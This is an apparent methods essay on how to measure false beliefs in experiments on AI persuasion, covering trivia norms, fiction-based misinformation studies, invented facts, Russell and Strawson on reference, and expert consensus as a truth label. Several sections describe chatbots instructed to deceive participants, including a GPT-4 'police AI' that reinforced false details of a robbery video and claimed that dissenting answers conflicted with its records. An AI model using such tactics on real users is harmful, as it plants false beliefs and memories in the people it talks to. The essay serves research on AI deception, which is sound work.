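A story containing factual errors can mislead even people who know the correct answers. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked participants general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. On the final test, participants repeated errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb" even when they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

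The figures from the 2022 experiment fit that result. If misleading references affect known and unknown facts equally, and people know about 30.6 percent of the answers, the loss of correct answers should be about 0.306 × 31.9, or 9.8 points. The actual loss was 9.4 points. This is only a consistency check, since the 2022 experiment didn't test the same people's knowledge beforehand, but it suggests that the loss was small because few people knew the answers, not because those who knew them were especially resistant.

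A practical worry with Fazio and colleagues' design is that an early quiz could change what it measures. Someone who has just recalled that the Pacific is the largest ocean might be better prepared to spot the story's error. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* compared participants who studied the questions and answers together with participants who had to retrieve the answers themselves, and found that only recent study gave protection. A first quiz without feedback is therefore a fairly safe way to measure starting beliefs about trivia. If the experimenter also shows the correct answers, participants can learn them, which could shrink the story's effect.

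### Warnings and sentence-by-sentence checking

Participants were tested on matters in a story they had just read, so they may have given the story's answers only because they assumed the experimenter wanted them. If so, telling them that the story contained errors should have removed most of the effect.

Marsh and Fazio (2006) found in *Learning errors from fiction* that warnings did not reduce students' reliance on the stories. In a second experiment, they warned everyone and compared a version written for readers of about 12 with a harder one for readers of about 18. Students who read the easier version repeated just as many of the story's errors, even though it should have left them more attention for noticing mistakes. When later researchers presented the stories more slowly, participants reproduced more errors.

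In Marsh and Fazio's third experiment, participants had to judge each sentence as they read and press a key when they noticed an error. This reduced false answers on the later test. Dreyer (2013), who summarised the experiments for a blog on the psychology of fiction, reports that participants still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed. Ignorance and politeness do not easily explain these repeated errors, since the readers had identified the sentences as wrong a short time before.

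The low rate for noticed errors may be only partly due to noticing them, because people are more likely to notice an error when they know the fact well and might have answered correctly anyway. Random assignment gives better evidence, because it compares everyone who received the checking task, including those who missed most of the errors, with everyone who didn't.

*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) replaced trivia with broader assertions, such as "seat belts save lives" and its opposite, embedded in a 19-page story about a kidnapping. In a preliminary survey, students saw the true and false forms of each assertion side by side and picked the more accurate one. The researchers replaced three assertions that too few students got right. On the final 16, an average of 92 percent of students chose the correct form.

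Participants later misjudged 29.4 percent of the test statements if the story had presented the false form, and 14.5 percent if it had presented the true form. A separate group that read an unrelated detective story also misjudged 14.5 percent. The false assertions therefore doubled the error rate, while the true ones made no difference, probably because most participants already accepted them. Without the unrelated story, the experiment would have shown the same 15-point gap, but researchers couldn't have told whether it came from false assertions misleading people or true ones informing them.

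In their last experiment, Rapp and colleagues removed the characters' arguments for each assertion from the story, then randomly assigned 96 students to read it normally, correct its factual errors in pencil, or mark them with a highlighter.

| Task while reading | Errors after true assertions | Errors after false assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Correct the errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |
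| Highlight the errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both checking tasks removed the difference between true and false assertions. Participants in the correction group later misjudged 27 percent of the statements related to false assertions they had failed to mark, and those in the highlighting group misjudged 23 percent. For false assertions they had marked, the figure was 4 percent or less. Better-informed readers mark more errors, so this comparison of marked and unmarked assertions has the problem described above, unlike the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

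Telling participants to look for falsehoods, or interrupting their reading to ask for accuracy ratings, may therefore suppress the effect being studied. A general warning seems to suppress the effect much less, at least for stories. In an experiment on persuasion by AI, it is safer to ask for ratings before and after the conversation than during it.

### Changing the narrator

The 2022 experiment also varied the narrator's reliability. Reliable narrators had good memories and took things seriously, while unreliable ones were forgetful or undependable. Readers gave the story's false answer to 40.6 percent of the relevant questions after a reliable narrator and 32.3 percent after an unreliable one.

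A second experiment, with 52 students, used a new story and focused on the narrator's expertise. In one version, the narrator read all her textbooks and remembered them. In the other, she had a poor memory and tended to leave out or invent details. The rate of false answers was 53.4 percent with the credible narrator and 39.4 percent with the less credible one. Students who read the less credible narrator also kept more of their correct knowledge, answering 25.1 percent of the misleading items correctly, against 13.2 percent for the other group. The narrator made no detectable difference for facts that the story presented accurately. Including both accurate and misleading references allowed the experiment to show that distrust reduced the acceptance of falsehoods without measurably reducing true beliefs.

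People repeated nearly two-fifths of a narrator's errors even though she openly invented details, so her openness protected them surprisingly little. The finding also means that results with trivia depend on what participants think of the source. An experiment using a chatbot with a reputation for accuracy may give a different result from one using an unfamiliar chatbot with identical arguments.

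The third experiment used true-or-false statements that participants answered quickly. They accepted 70.9 percent of the false claims they had read from the credible narrator and 57.6 percent of those from the other narrator, but they also accepted 41.9 percent of false statements unrelated to the story. In the first experiment, which used open questions, only 4.6 percent of answers after a neutral reference matched the story's falsehood. The true-or-false format lets people guess and shows them the falsehood. Readers therefore cannot interpret a result such as "58 percent accepted the false claim" unless they know how the experimenter asked the question and how many people accept such claims without reading anything.

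### Falsehoods that the text never states

Readers can also form a false belief that the text never states. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, participants read stories with correct, neutral or misleading references to facts about the world. They could combine each reference with another in a later sentence to draw a further conclusion. Participants drew and retained these conclusions whether or not the conclusions were true, even when many sentences separated the two references.

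Suppose a sailor in a story boasts that her ship is halfway across the largest ocean on Earth, and several pages later her navigator reports that they are in the middle of the Atlantic. Neither character says that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, but a reader who combines the two statements will conclude that it is, unless they know better and decide that the sailor is mistaken.

As with paltering, a fact-checker who assessed the story one sentence at a time could pass both sentences and miss the false belief. Trivia works well for detecting such beliefs because the experimenter can write down the conclusion in advance, confirm that it is false, and compare readers who saw both halves with readers who saw only one. With a political topic, it would be harder to specify every conclusion a reader might reasonably draw.

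The experimenter can also use inferred facts to test how far a belief has spread to related beliefs. Someone who accepts that the Atlantic is the largest ocean should also say that the Pacific is smaller than the Atlantic. A question about the Pacific uses different words from the story, so a participant can't answer it just by recalling the phrase "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean".

### A wrong answer is not always a belief

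The main uncertainty about using trivia to measure false belief is whether participants in these experiments come to believe the errors. A test question can bring to mind the phrase a participant read most recently, and they may write it down without considering whether it is true. The term "knowledge neglect" describes this kind of lapse. A student who knew two weeks ago that Edison invented the light bulb and now writes "Franklin" may have changed their mind, or may correct themselves as soon as someone asks "Are you sure?"

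There is some evidence that participants were doing more than repeating the story when they made these errors. Marsh and colleagues found that participants could correctly say that an answer had appeared in the story, yet often believed that they had known it before reading, even when the answer was false and they were unlikely to have met it anywhere else. The failure of warnings also counts against the idea that participants were knowingly giving the story's version. Neither result rules out the possibility that they were recalling answers quickly and carelessly.

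Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity in several ways. Rapp and colleagues told participants to answer according to what was "true in everyday life", which makes clear that the test isn't about the story. Confidence ratings help to separate firm beliefs from hesitant guesses, although people can be confident about an answer just because it came to mind easily. A delayed test is better still, since participants who remember a phrase after five minutes may have forgotten it after two weeks. Broader false assertions have still influenced readers after two weeks, and in one experiment their influence grew. Single-word trivia could behave differently, so experimenters need to test the delay with the items they plan to use.

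The low stakes of trivia make an experiment easier to justify ethically but less realistic. Someone who leaves thinking that the Atlantic is the largest ocean will probably suffer no harm, and a one-line debriefing can give them the answer. But participants also have little reason to defend the correct belief or examine an argument against it, because changing their mind would probably neither harm them nor disappoint their friends.

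In most of these stories the fact was also a minor detail, mentioned in passing. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* sets out two opposite predictions about how absorption in the story affects readers. It could make them less likely to draw on what they know, so that they miss errors, or it could direct their attention to the plot and make them forget incidental details. An AI persuader, by contrast, puts the claim at the centre of the conversation and gives reasons for it.

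Many trivia questions also leave little to argue about. Whether Edison or Franklin invented the light bulb is a matter of record, so a persuader who supports Franklin has to invent evidence or simply insist. The participant then decides mainly on trust in the source, as with the narrators. Questions about which of two oceans or countries is larger allow slightly better arguments, because a persuader can cite true but misleading facts. These questions are better for studying the quality of an AI's reasoning, but confident invention is still likely to work better on them than in most real disputes.

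### Participants who look up the answers

Anyone taking part from home can look up the name of the largest ocean in a few seconds. Suppose persuasion lowers correct answers by D points among people who answer unaided, and the same share λ of every group looks up the answer and always gets it right. The measured drop is then (1 − λ)D. If the real drop were 15 points and one participant in five looked up the answer, the measured drop would be 12 points.

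Unequal searching distorts the results much more. Some people may look up the answer because a persuader contradicts what they think, while the control group has no such prompt. Suppose 60 percent of people know the answer unaided, persuasion cuts this to 45 percent, and 30 percent of the persuaded group search compared with 10 percent of the control group. The persuaded group then scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 61.5 percent, and the control group scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64 percent. The measured effect is 2.5 points when the real effect is 15, so an experimenter might report that the AI was almost harmless.

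Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, found that some kinds of participant looked up answers more often than others, and that asking people to commit to answering unaided reduced the rate. The rate in one sample is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and experimenters have good reason to measure it directly.

An experimenter can use the norms to do this by adding a few questions that almost nobody can answer from memory, such as some of the quarter that Tauber and colleagues' students could not answer. If 1 percent of people answer them correctly under supervision and 11 percent do so online, the share who search is roughly (0.11 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or 10 percent. People may search more often for hard questions than for easy ones, so this figure is better treated as an upper estimate for the rest of the quiz. The experimenter should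 also compare the rate in the persuaded and control groups, for the reason shown in the example above.

Time limits also help keep participants from looking up answers. In the speeded version of the narrator experiment, participants took about three seconds to read and answer each statement, which leaves no time for a search. But a short limit also makes people rely on whatever comes to mind first, which makes it harder to tell whether they believe a statement or just remember a phrase. Paying people for correct answers encourages them to think, but also to search.

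Whether experimenters should prevent participants from searching for answers depends on the experiment's purpose. Measuring how an AI's arguments change beliefs requires unaided answers. Outside the laboratory, though, people who doubt a chatbot can check what it said, so an experiment that forbids checking may overstate how many would remain misled. Experimenters can address this by letting a randomly assigned group search and recording what its members do.

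### Giving the AI the answers

An AI told to mislead people about a fact needs to have learned the correct answer. Modern language models have probably learned the answers to most of the well-known questions in the norms, which have been in print for decades. On an obscure question, a model may have learned a wrong answer and so argue for the truth when told to deceive.

The size of this problem is easy to estimate for questions with two options. Let k be the share of questions on which the AI has the right answer in mind. Let D be the drop in correct answers when an AI argues for the wrong option, and H the rise when it argues for the right one. If a mistaken AI argues as well as an informed one, an AI told to mislead will produce an average drop of

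kD − (1 − k)H

With D at 15 points, H at 10 and k at 0.8, the drop is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. The AI's ability to mislead people with a chosen argument is 15 points, and its ignorance accounts for the five-point difference. An AI told to help would produce a rise of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points instead of 10.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving the answers to both the AI and the human persuaders. This also made the comparison fairer, because an AI that knew more trivia than the humans would otherwise have seemed more persuasive even if it argued no better.

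Supplying the answers limits what the results mean. People who ask a chatbot about an obscure fact don't usually give it the correct answer first, and a chatbot trying to help can mislead them by mistake. An experiment that supplies the answers removes such mistakes, so it measures how well an informed persuader can move people in a chosen direction, not how often these mistakes occur.

Researchers can study both by quizzing the AI on every item before they recruit anyone, using the same model and settings as in the experiment. The AI's score gives k. They can also give the AI the answer key in one condition, withhold it in another, and compare the results. If the AI already knows nearly all the answers, the two conditions should differ little, and researchers can leave out the key without losing much. If the AI fails on a large share of the questions, the average result without the key mixes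 deception with error, and researchers can separate them only by breaking down the results by whether the AI knew the answer.

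## Invented facts

With trivia, an experimenter has to estimate how many participants already knew the answer and how many looked it up. Inventing the fact seems to remove both problems. Some researchers put a made-up answer beside a real one, some make up a whole person, place or event, and others show participants a video or an article and then have an AI misdescribe it. These methods leave participants with very different evidence, and it isn't obvious that a claim about a made-up person can be false.

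### A made-up answer beside a real one

Liu and colleagues added 18 "illusion" questions to their trivia to test whether a persuader could get people to accept something that doesn't exist. One asks whether the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila or Port Alba, and another whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the Oiticica.

They modelled the questions on the Moses illusion. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wrong name is easy to miss because people are thinking about the number. However, when an illusion question contains a made-up name, that name is almost always one of the two answers, so participants look straight at it. The question closest to the original is which country has Valyrian as an official language. Valyrian comes from the television series *Game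 of Thrones*, and the right answer is "None".

Liu and colleagues describe the wrong answers as entirely fabricated, but at least five of the 18 are real: Martin Luther King, insects, Malta, the name Oscar and the job of Formula One driver. Another wrong answer gives "Jack F. Kennedy" instead of Agatha Christie as the best-selling author, and Jack was President Kennedy's nickname. An average over all 18 can't show how readily people accept things that don't exist, so an experimenter who wants to measure that should report the invented answers separately.

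A made-up answer also gives an honest persuader an extra argument, which is that the thing doesn't exist. Claude told one participant that New Tasmania "isn't even a real place" and another that *The Ballet of the Swan* isn't a real painting. An honest persuader couldn't use this argument against a real place such as the Atlantic. Some of the truth advantage on these questions may therefore come from invented answers being easier to dismiss.

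A persuader can use the extra argument only if they know that the other answer is made up, and they may not know this even when they know the correct answer. Liu and colleagues gave human and AI persuaders the correct answer, but the AI's instructions labelled these questions "Trivia" and didn't mention that the other answer might be made up. When one participant asked who had painted *The Ballet of the Swan*, the human persuader replied that he didn't know that painting.

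### Made-up people and events

Political scientists often invent candidates for office. In a typical experiment, participants read short profiles of several candidates and rate each one. They then see a news item or social-media post that accuses some of the candidates of wrongdoing, and in some cases a correction follows. Finally, they rate all the candidates again. The experimenter can choose at random which candidates to accuse, which nobody could do with real politicians.

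An experimenter who wants to measure false belief has to ask about the false claim itself, because the claim can affect attitudes even after people stop believing it. In three experiments, Thorson (2016, *Belief Echoes*) found that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. A participant can thus stop believing that a candidate took a bribe and still like the candidate less. The false-belief shift would then be zero, but the candidate's rating would remain lower.

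Invented news may be about a real person or an invented one, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. A report that a real minister resigned yesterday is false if she is still in office. The truth label is harder to defend when the minister never existed.

### Facts fixed by a video or an article

The third method puts false details into questions about something participants have watched, so it doesn't require a made-up world. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, 50 of them went on without an interview, while the other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers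 dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

Fifty participants answered these questions in a written survey, 50 answered a chatbot that only read them out, and 50 answered a chatbot that used GPT-4 to respond to each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to a police AI. They instructed the GPT-4 version to confirm answers that fitted the false details, often elaborating on them, and to tell people who disagreed that their answer was, for example, "not consistent with what most people said".

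Everyone then rated 25 statements about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone rated one of the five false details above 4. They repeated the test a week later with 194 of the participants.

| Interview | False details accepted at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
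| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, though the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of people. On average, participants who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 1.82 of the five details.

Compared with people who had no interview, the chatbot's effect fell from 25.6 points to 16.4 in a week, a loss of more than a third. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the effect lasted, because the figure for people the chatbot interviewed hardly changed, but the figure for people with no interview nearly doubled. The first test may have caused some of that rise, since it asked people whether they had seen a tattoo on a robber when nobody had mentioned one to them before. A control group that took only the later test would show how much the first one contributed.

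The GPT-4 chatbot repeated the false details, added to them and appealed to evidence, whereas the scripted chatbot only asked the questions. The 9.6-point difference between them measures the effect of that feedback. A human interviewer with the same instructions might have had as large an effect, but the experiment did not include one.

The researchers also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories with the GPT-4 chatbot as without an interview, averaging 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from any rating that counted as a false memory, so every false memory scores at least 1. The average of 0.475 must therefore include zeros for people who had no false memories. The doubling partly reflects the larger number of people with false memories, and doesn't show that people held each memory twice as firmly.

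In a second experiment, described in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, there were three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and 36 people in each condition. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 15 questions about whether a point had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were misinformation.

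People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely recalled the most points and correctly recalled the fewest. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues state in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be right, because a moderate effect can remain uncertain with only 36 people per condition. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a web article about the experiment, puts the rate for the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control group's, but an unsigned secondary source is weak support for a precise number.

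In an example of the misinformation from the web article, the chatbot was discussing shoplifting when it mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. A participant might believe the rumour and remember that it came from the chatbot. That person would correctly answer that the article they had read didn't mention it, and the test would record no false memory. Someone else might wrongly remember reading the rumour in the article without believing it. To find out whether the chatbot changed what people believe about the grants, the experimenter needs to ask about that separately.

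Researchers can also use pictures to establish the facts. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 200 people saw original images and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. Videos generated from edited images produced 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited images did.

In all these experiments, anyone with the original material can check the truth label, but the label covers only what the material contains. Chan and colleagues' video shows a real robbery from 2019, and the footage can't rule out a tattoo under a robber's sleeve or a car waiting round the corner. So "The video shows a robber with a tattoo" is a safer target claim than "One of the robbers had a tattoo".

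### Whether a claim about nothing can be false

Suppose an experimenter invents a politician called Senator Halvick and asks participants to rate the claim "Senator Halvick took a bribe". Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether a claim like this, about someone who doesn't exist, is false.

Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), used the example "The present King of France is bald". He argued that the sentence makes three claims at once: that there is a king of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald. With K for "is king of France" and B for "is bald", the analysis is

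∃x [Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx]

In words, there is an x who is king of France, anyone who is king of France is x, and x is bald. France has no king, so the first part is false, which makes the whole sentence false. Russell treated a name such as "Apollo" as short for a description such as "the sun-god", and the same treatment makes the claim about Senator Halvick false.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). In his view, a speaker who uses the sentence today assumes that there is a king rather than claiming it. Since there is no king, the speaker has said nothing true or false. The sentence is still meaningful, because someone could have used it to say something true or false when France had a king. In support, Strawson argued that if a stranger asked whether the King of France was bald, most of us would reply that France has no king rather than just answer "no".

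This disagreement matters to experimenters who want matching true and false claims, because a natural way to get them is to add "Senator Halvick did not take a bribe" and label it true. On Strawson's view, neither the original claim nor its negation has a truth value. On Russell's, the negation is also false if it means that there is such a senator and he took no bribe. It is true only if it means that no such senator took one, which would be an odd thing to ask participants. If every claim labelled true is really false, f is 1 in the formula for label errors, and the measured truth advantage is zero whatever the real one is, even with no errors among the claims labelled false.

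Rewording avoids the dispute in most cases. "There is a US senator called Halvick" is false on both views, because it states that the senator exists instead of assuming it. Moving the invented name out of the subject also helps. Strawson later accepted, in *Identifying Reference and Truth-Values* (1964), that "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" can be plainly false, since it is about the exhibition.

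| Claim | Russell | Strawson | Wording that avoids the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Alba has a deep harbour | False | Neither true nor false | "There is a city called Port Alba in Vanuatu" |
| The capital of Vanuatu is Port Alba | False | False, on his later view | No change needed |
| Senator Halvick took a bribe | False | Neither true nor false | "According to the article, Senator Halvick took a bribe" |

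Liu and colleagues' two-option format also avoids the problem, because they only needed to know that Port Vila is the capital to mark an answer.

An answer of "no" is ambiguous when the question assumes something false. Someone who answers "no" to Chan and colleagues' question about the camera and the car might mean that there was no camera or that there was no car. This was fine in the interview, which was meant to introduce the car without people noticing. A test of what people believe should ask separately whether the robbers came by car.

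Asking whether something exists suggests that it might not. Experimenters can reduce this effect by asking such questions after the other ratings and mixing in questions about real places and people.

### True in the story and true in the world

Adding "according to the article" to a claim makes it a claim about the article rather than about the world. David Lewis analyzed the meaning of such phrases in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" isn't true of any real detective, but it becomes true when "In the Holmes stories" is added at the start.

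More is true in a story than its author wrote down. Lewis's example is that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Conan Doyle didn't need to mention this, since it follows from the map of London. Lewis's explanation is roughly that a claim is true in a story if it is true in certain possible worlds. These are the worlds most like ours in which someone tells the story as known fact. He also gave a second version, which replaces the facts about our world with what people in the author's community generally believed.

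The two versions give different answers when a common belief is wrong and the story doesn't mention the subject. An experimenter who asks "In the story, is it true that ...?" should therefore ask only about things the text settles.

On Lewis's account, readers can reasonably assume that real facts hold in a story. They can form false beliefs when they also assume that a story's facts hold in the real world. Suppose a short story describes a warehouse fire in an invented town. A faulty heater starts the fire, the heat sets off one sprinkler, and every other sprinkler in the building comes on at once. Films have made this last detail familiar, but in an ordinary sprinkler system, heat has to set off each sprinkler separately.

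| Test question | Answer that fits the story | Answer that fits the world |
|---|---|---|
| In the story, what started the fire? | A faulty heater | Not applicable |
| In the story, did one sprinkler set off the others? | Yes | Not applicable |
| In ordinary real buildings, does one sprinkler set off the others? | Yes | No |
| Is the town in the story a real place? | Yes | No |

A reader who answers that a heater started the fire has understood the story and hasn't been misled. The third question measures a false belief about the world, so it needs a true-or-false label from outside the story, as trivia does. If the experimenter asks only "Does one sprinkler set off the others?", a participant can't tell whether the question is about the story or about real buildings. Rapp and colleagues dealt with the same ambiguity by telling participants to answer according to everyday life.

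How the experimenter presents the text matters just as much. If participants know they are reading fiction, they can accept its account of the fire without being mistaken about the world. If the experimenter presents the same text as a news report, participants who accept it will wrongly believe that the town exists and that a warehouse there burned down.

### What invention makes possible

An experimenter who invents a fire doesn't need norms to find out who already knows the cause, and can make the same claim true for some participants and false for others. Half could read an investigator's report with evidence that a faulty heater caused the fire, and the other half a report with equally good evidence for arson. An AI would then argue for one cause or the other.

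Suppose the AI moves people 24 points towards the heater when the heater is the true cause, and 16 when it isn't. For arson, the figures are 18 and 10. The truth advantage is 8 points for each cause. An experimenter who used only the version with the heater as the true cause would compare 24 with 10 and find an advantage of 14 points. The extra 6 points arise because the heater is easier to argue for than arson. With trivia or political claims, the experimenter can't make the same claim true for one group and false for another, so this distortion is much harder to remove.

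This design needs the investigator's report because the experiment can measure whether truth helps only if participants can see evidence for the invented fact. If the experimenter decided in private that arson was the cause, neither the AI nor the participant would have any evidence of it. The AI would argue equally well for both causes, and the truth advantage would be zero even if truth helps persuasion elsewhere.

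Invented facts are also easy to retract. The experimenter can say afterwards that there was no Senator Halvick, and if Thorson's belief echoes persist, they harm no real politician's reputation. Other false beliefs need a more specific correction. Learning that the town was imaginary wouldn't correct the mistake about sprinklers, and people who falsely remember a tattoo from a real robbery may need to watch the video again.

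### Trusting the only source

Participants who know nothing about the fire except what an AI tells them may be justified in believing it. David Hume thought people should trust testimony only as far as experience shows that kind of source to be reliable, while Thomas Reid thought trust was a reasonable default. Either view can allow someone to accept an ordinary report from a source that has usually been right.

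Probability gives a standard for how far belief should move. Let p be the probability that a participant gives to a claim beforehand, and r the probability that the source is right. If the source supports the claim, the participant's new probability should be

rp ÷ [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)]

With two equally likely causes, p is 0.5 and the answer is r. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and says "arson", belief in arson should rise from 50 to 90 percent. If the experimenter had made the heater the true cause, they would record a false-belief shift of 40 points, even though the participant had responded perfectly to the evidence. The measure is correct, because the AI did mislead the participant, but it doesn't show that the participant was gullible.

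The right response depends on what participants know about the source. Liu and colleagues told participants that a partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and chose at random whether each attempt was truthful or deceptive. With even odds of deception, r is 0.5, so the persuader's word alone should not change anyone's belief. By this standard, a participant who had heard of neither Port Vila nor Port Alba and trusted the persuader anyway made a mistake. But participants didn't know the exact odds, and may have reasonably guessed that most partners would be helpful.

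Participants who have their own evidence can weigh it against what a source tells them. Suppose a witness to the robbery is 90 percent sure that the robbers came on foot, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time says that they came by car. The witness should consider the two equally likely. Some movement towards the false detail is therefore reasonable, especially when the source claims to be a police AI with access to records. Chan and colleagues' participants may have trusted it for that reason. But a witness with a clear memory would find it hard to justify an answer well above the midpoint.

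The video is also more realistic than a made-up senator, because people usually have some belief about a subject before anyone tries to mislead them about it. A claim about a made-up senator doesn't replace an earlier belief, so the experiment measures how people acquire a belief and not how they give one up. In Chan and colleagues' study, the chatbot appears to have changed an existing belief. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported having seen it.

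### Accidental matches and web searches

A made-up name may already belong to something real. Port'Alba is a gate in the old city of Naples, and the oiticica is a Brazilian tree. These coincidences don't make the wrong answers correct, but a participant who has heard the name may find the answer more believable for reasons the experimenter didn't consider. People's names are riskier because an accusation against an invented candidate might seem to be about a real person. If only one adult in a million had a particular full name, about 260 adults in the United States would share it. Experimenters should search for each name before using it, and check invented candidates against lists of people who have held or sought office.

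Participants can search for the claims too. Looking up a trivia question reveals only its answer, but a participant who looks up Senator Halvick and finds nothing may realise that the experimenter made him up. They may then distrust every other claim in the experiment.

This makes a little searching much more damaging. Suppose an experiment has ten invented candidates, and each participant has a 5 percent chance of looking up any one of them, independently of the others. Searching directly affects only 5 percent of the claims, but about 40 percent of participants (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will look up at least one candidate, and by the end they could know that the candidates aren't real. Liu and colleagues told participants that they would be excluded for searching the web, and asked them at the end whether they had used any outside help. Asking participants when they first suspected that something was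 invented would let the experimenter compare their answers before and after that point.

It also helps to invent things that people wouldn't expect to find online, such as a dispute between neighbours or a small fire decades ago. Alternatively, the experimenter can announce from the start that the town is imaginary and ask only what the evidence in the report supports. Participants who search for the town then learn nothing new. They don't come to believe that the town exists, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion about what started the fire.

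## Settled scientific claims and disproved conspiracy theories

The truth label for a scientific claim, such as that human activity is warming the climate, depends on the judgement of people who have spent years studying the evidence. In contrast, an experimenter who invents a warehouse fire also decides what caused it, and anyone can look up the largest ocean in an atlas.

### Expert agreement as a standard of truth

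An experimenter can reasonably call a scientific claim settled when nearly all the relevant experts accept it and can point to evidence that other experts have checked. Agreement alone isn't enough, because experts sometimes agree out of habit, with little evidence.

Assessment reports collect that judgement for a whole field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, asks hundreds of scientists to review the published research and write down what it supports. Its 2021 report on the physical science describes human influence on the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land as "unequivocal". Less certain findings come with a stated probability, which an experimenter can use directly in the formula for uncertain claims. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90 percent.

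The level of agreement found in surveys of scientists depends on who is surveyed. Doran and Zimmerman reported in 2009 that 82 percent of about 3,100 earth scientists considered human activity a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 75 (97 percent) agreed. These percentages measure agreement, not the probability that the claim is true. That probability should be much higher than 97 percent if the specialists reached their views independently, because so many people would rarely make the same mistake, but their number would add little to it if they had all relied on one study.

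For narrower questions, particularly in medicine, researchers write systematic reviews. They search for every study on a question by a method set in advance, judge each one's quality and combine the results. A 2021 review from Cochrane, which specialises in such reviews, found two studies on whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The studies covered about 1.2 million children, and the vaccinated children were no more likely to be autistic. The reviewers still rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, because neither study had randomly assigned children to go without the vaccine.

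Experts agree on a claim as it is worded, so an experimenter can't treat their agreement as evidence for a different claim. The surveys and reports above support the claim that human activity is warming the climate, but the claim that human activity caused a particular flood needs its own evidence.

### Advice that changed and advice that did not

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. The advice rested mainly on expert opinion, and the academy withdrew it in 2008 for lack of evidence. A British trial then randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut products or avoid them. Among those who had tested negative for peanut allergy at the start, 13.7 percent of those who avoided peanuts were allergic by age five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate them. Since 2017, American guidelines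 have recommended giving peanut products to high-risk infants within their first year.

In 2001, an experimenter who relied on official advice would have labelled "Avoiding peanuts protects high-risk infants from allergy" as true, and would then have repeated this harmful advice to any parents in the sample during debriefing. The experts agreed, but checking the basis for their agreement would have given the experimenter reason to leave the claim out.

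The British health department kept recommending the MMR vaccine through a long period of public doubt. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. The public's doubt was not evidence against the vaccine, and it would have been correct to label "The MMR vaccine causes autism" as false throughout this period.

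However, an agency's current position is not enough to justify a label. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. An experimenter who copied labels from that page would have changed one, even though no new study had overturned the research behind the Cochrane review. Labels for scientific claims therefore need to cite the evidence as well as the body that endorses the claims.

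### When is a conspiracy theory disproved?

Assessment reports rarely cover conspiracy theories. The closest equivalents are official inquiries, court cases and investigative journalism, but believers often regard the people who carry them out as part of the plot. Some conspiracy theories also turn out to be true. For example, the CIA tested drugs on people without their knowledge in a programme called MK-Ultra.

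Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to doubt conspiracy theories as a class. *Some problems with particularism* sets out the argument that people should be sceptical of the next conspiracy theory because so many past ones were false. Particularists think people should judge each theory on its own evidence. They can also cite history, since Edward Snowden's disclosure of mass surveillance in 2013 suggested that people had underestimated how often governments keep large secrets. The historical record is also incomplete because it leaves out conspiracies that stayed secret.

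The argument from history may be good enough for an experimenter who wants to know whether a large group of theories is mostly false, but it can't show whether any particular theory is false. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of reasoning ability, handles this by sorting claims into "verified" and "unverified" and treating the distinction as a stand-in for true and false. These labels accurately describe what the researchers know, but a participant who believes an unverified claim may be right.

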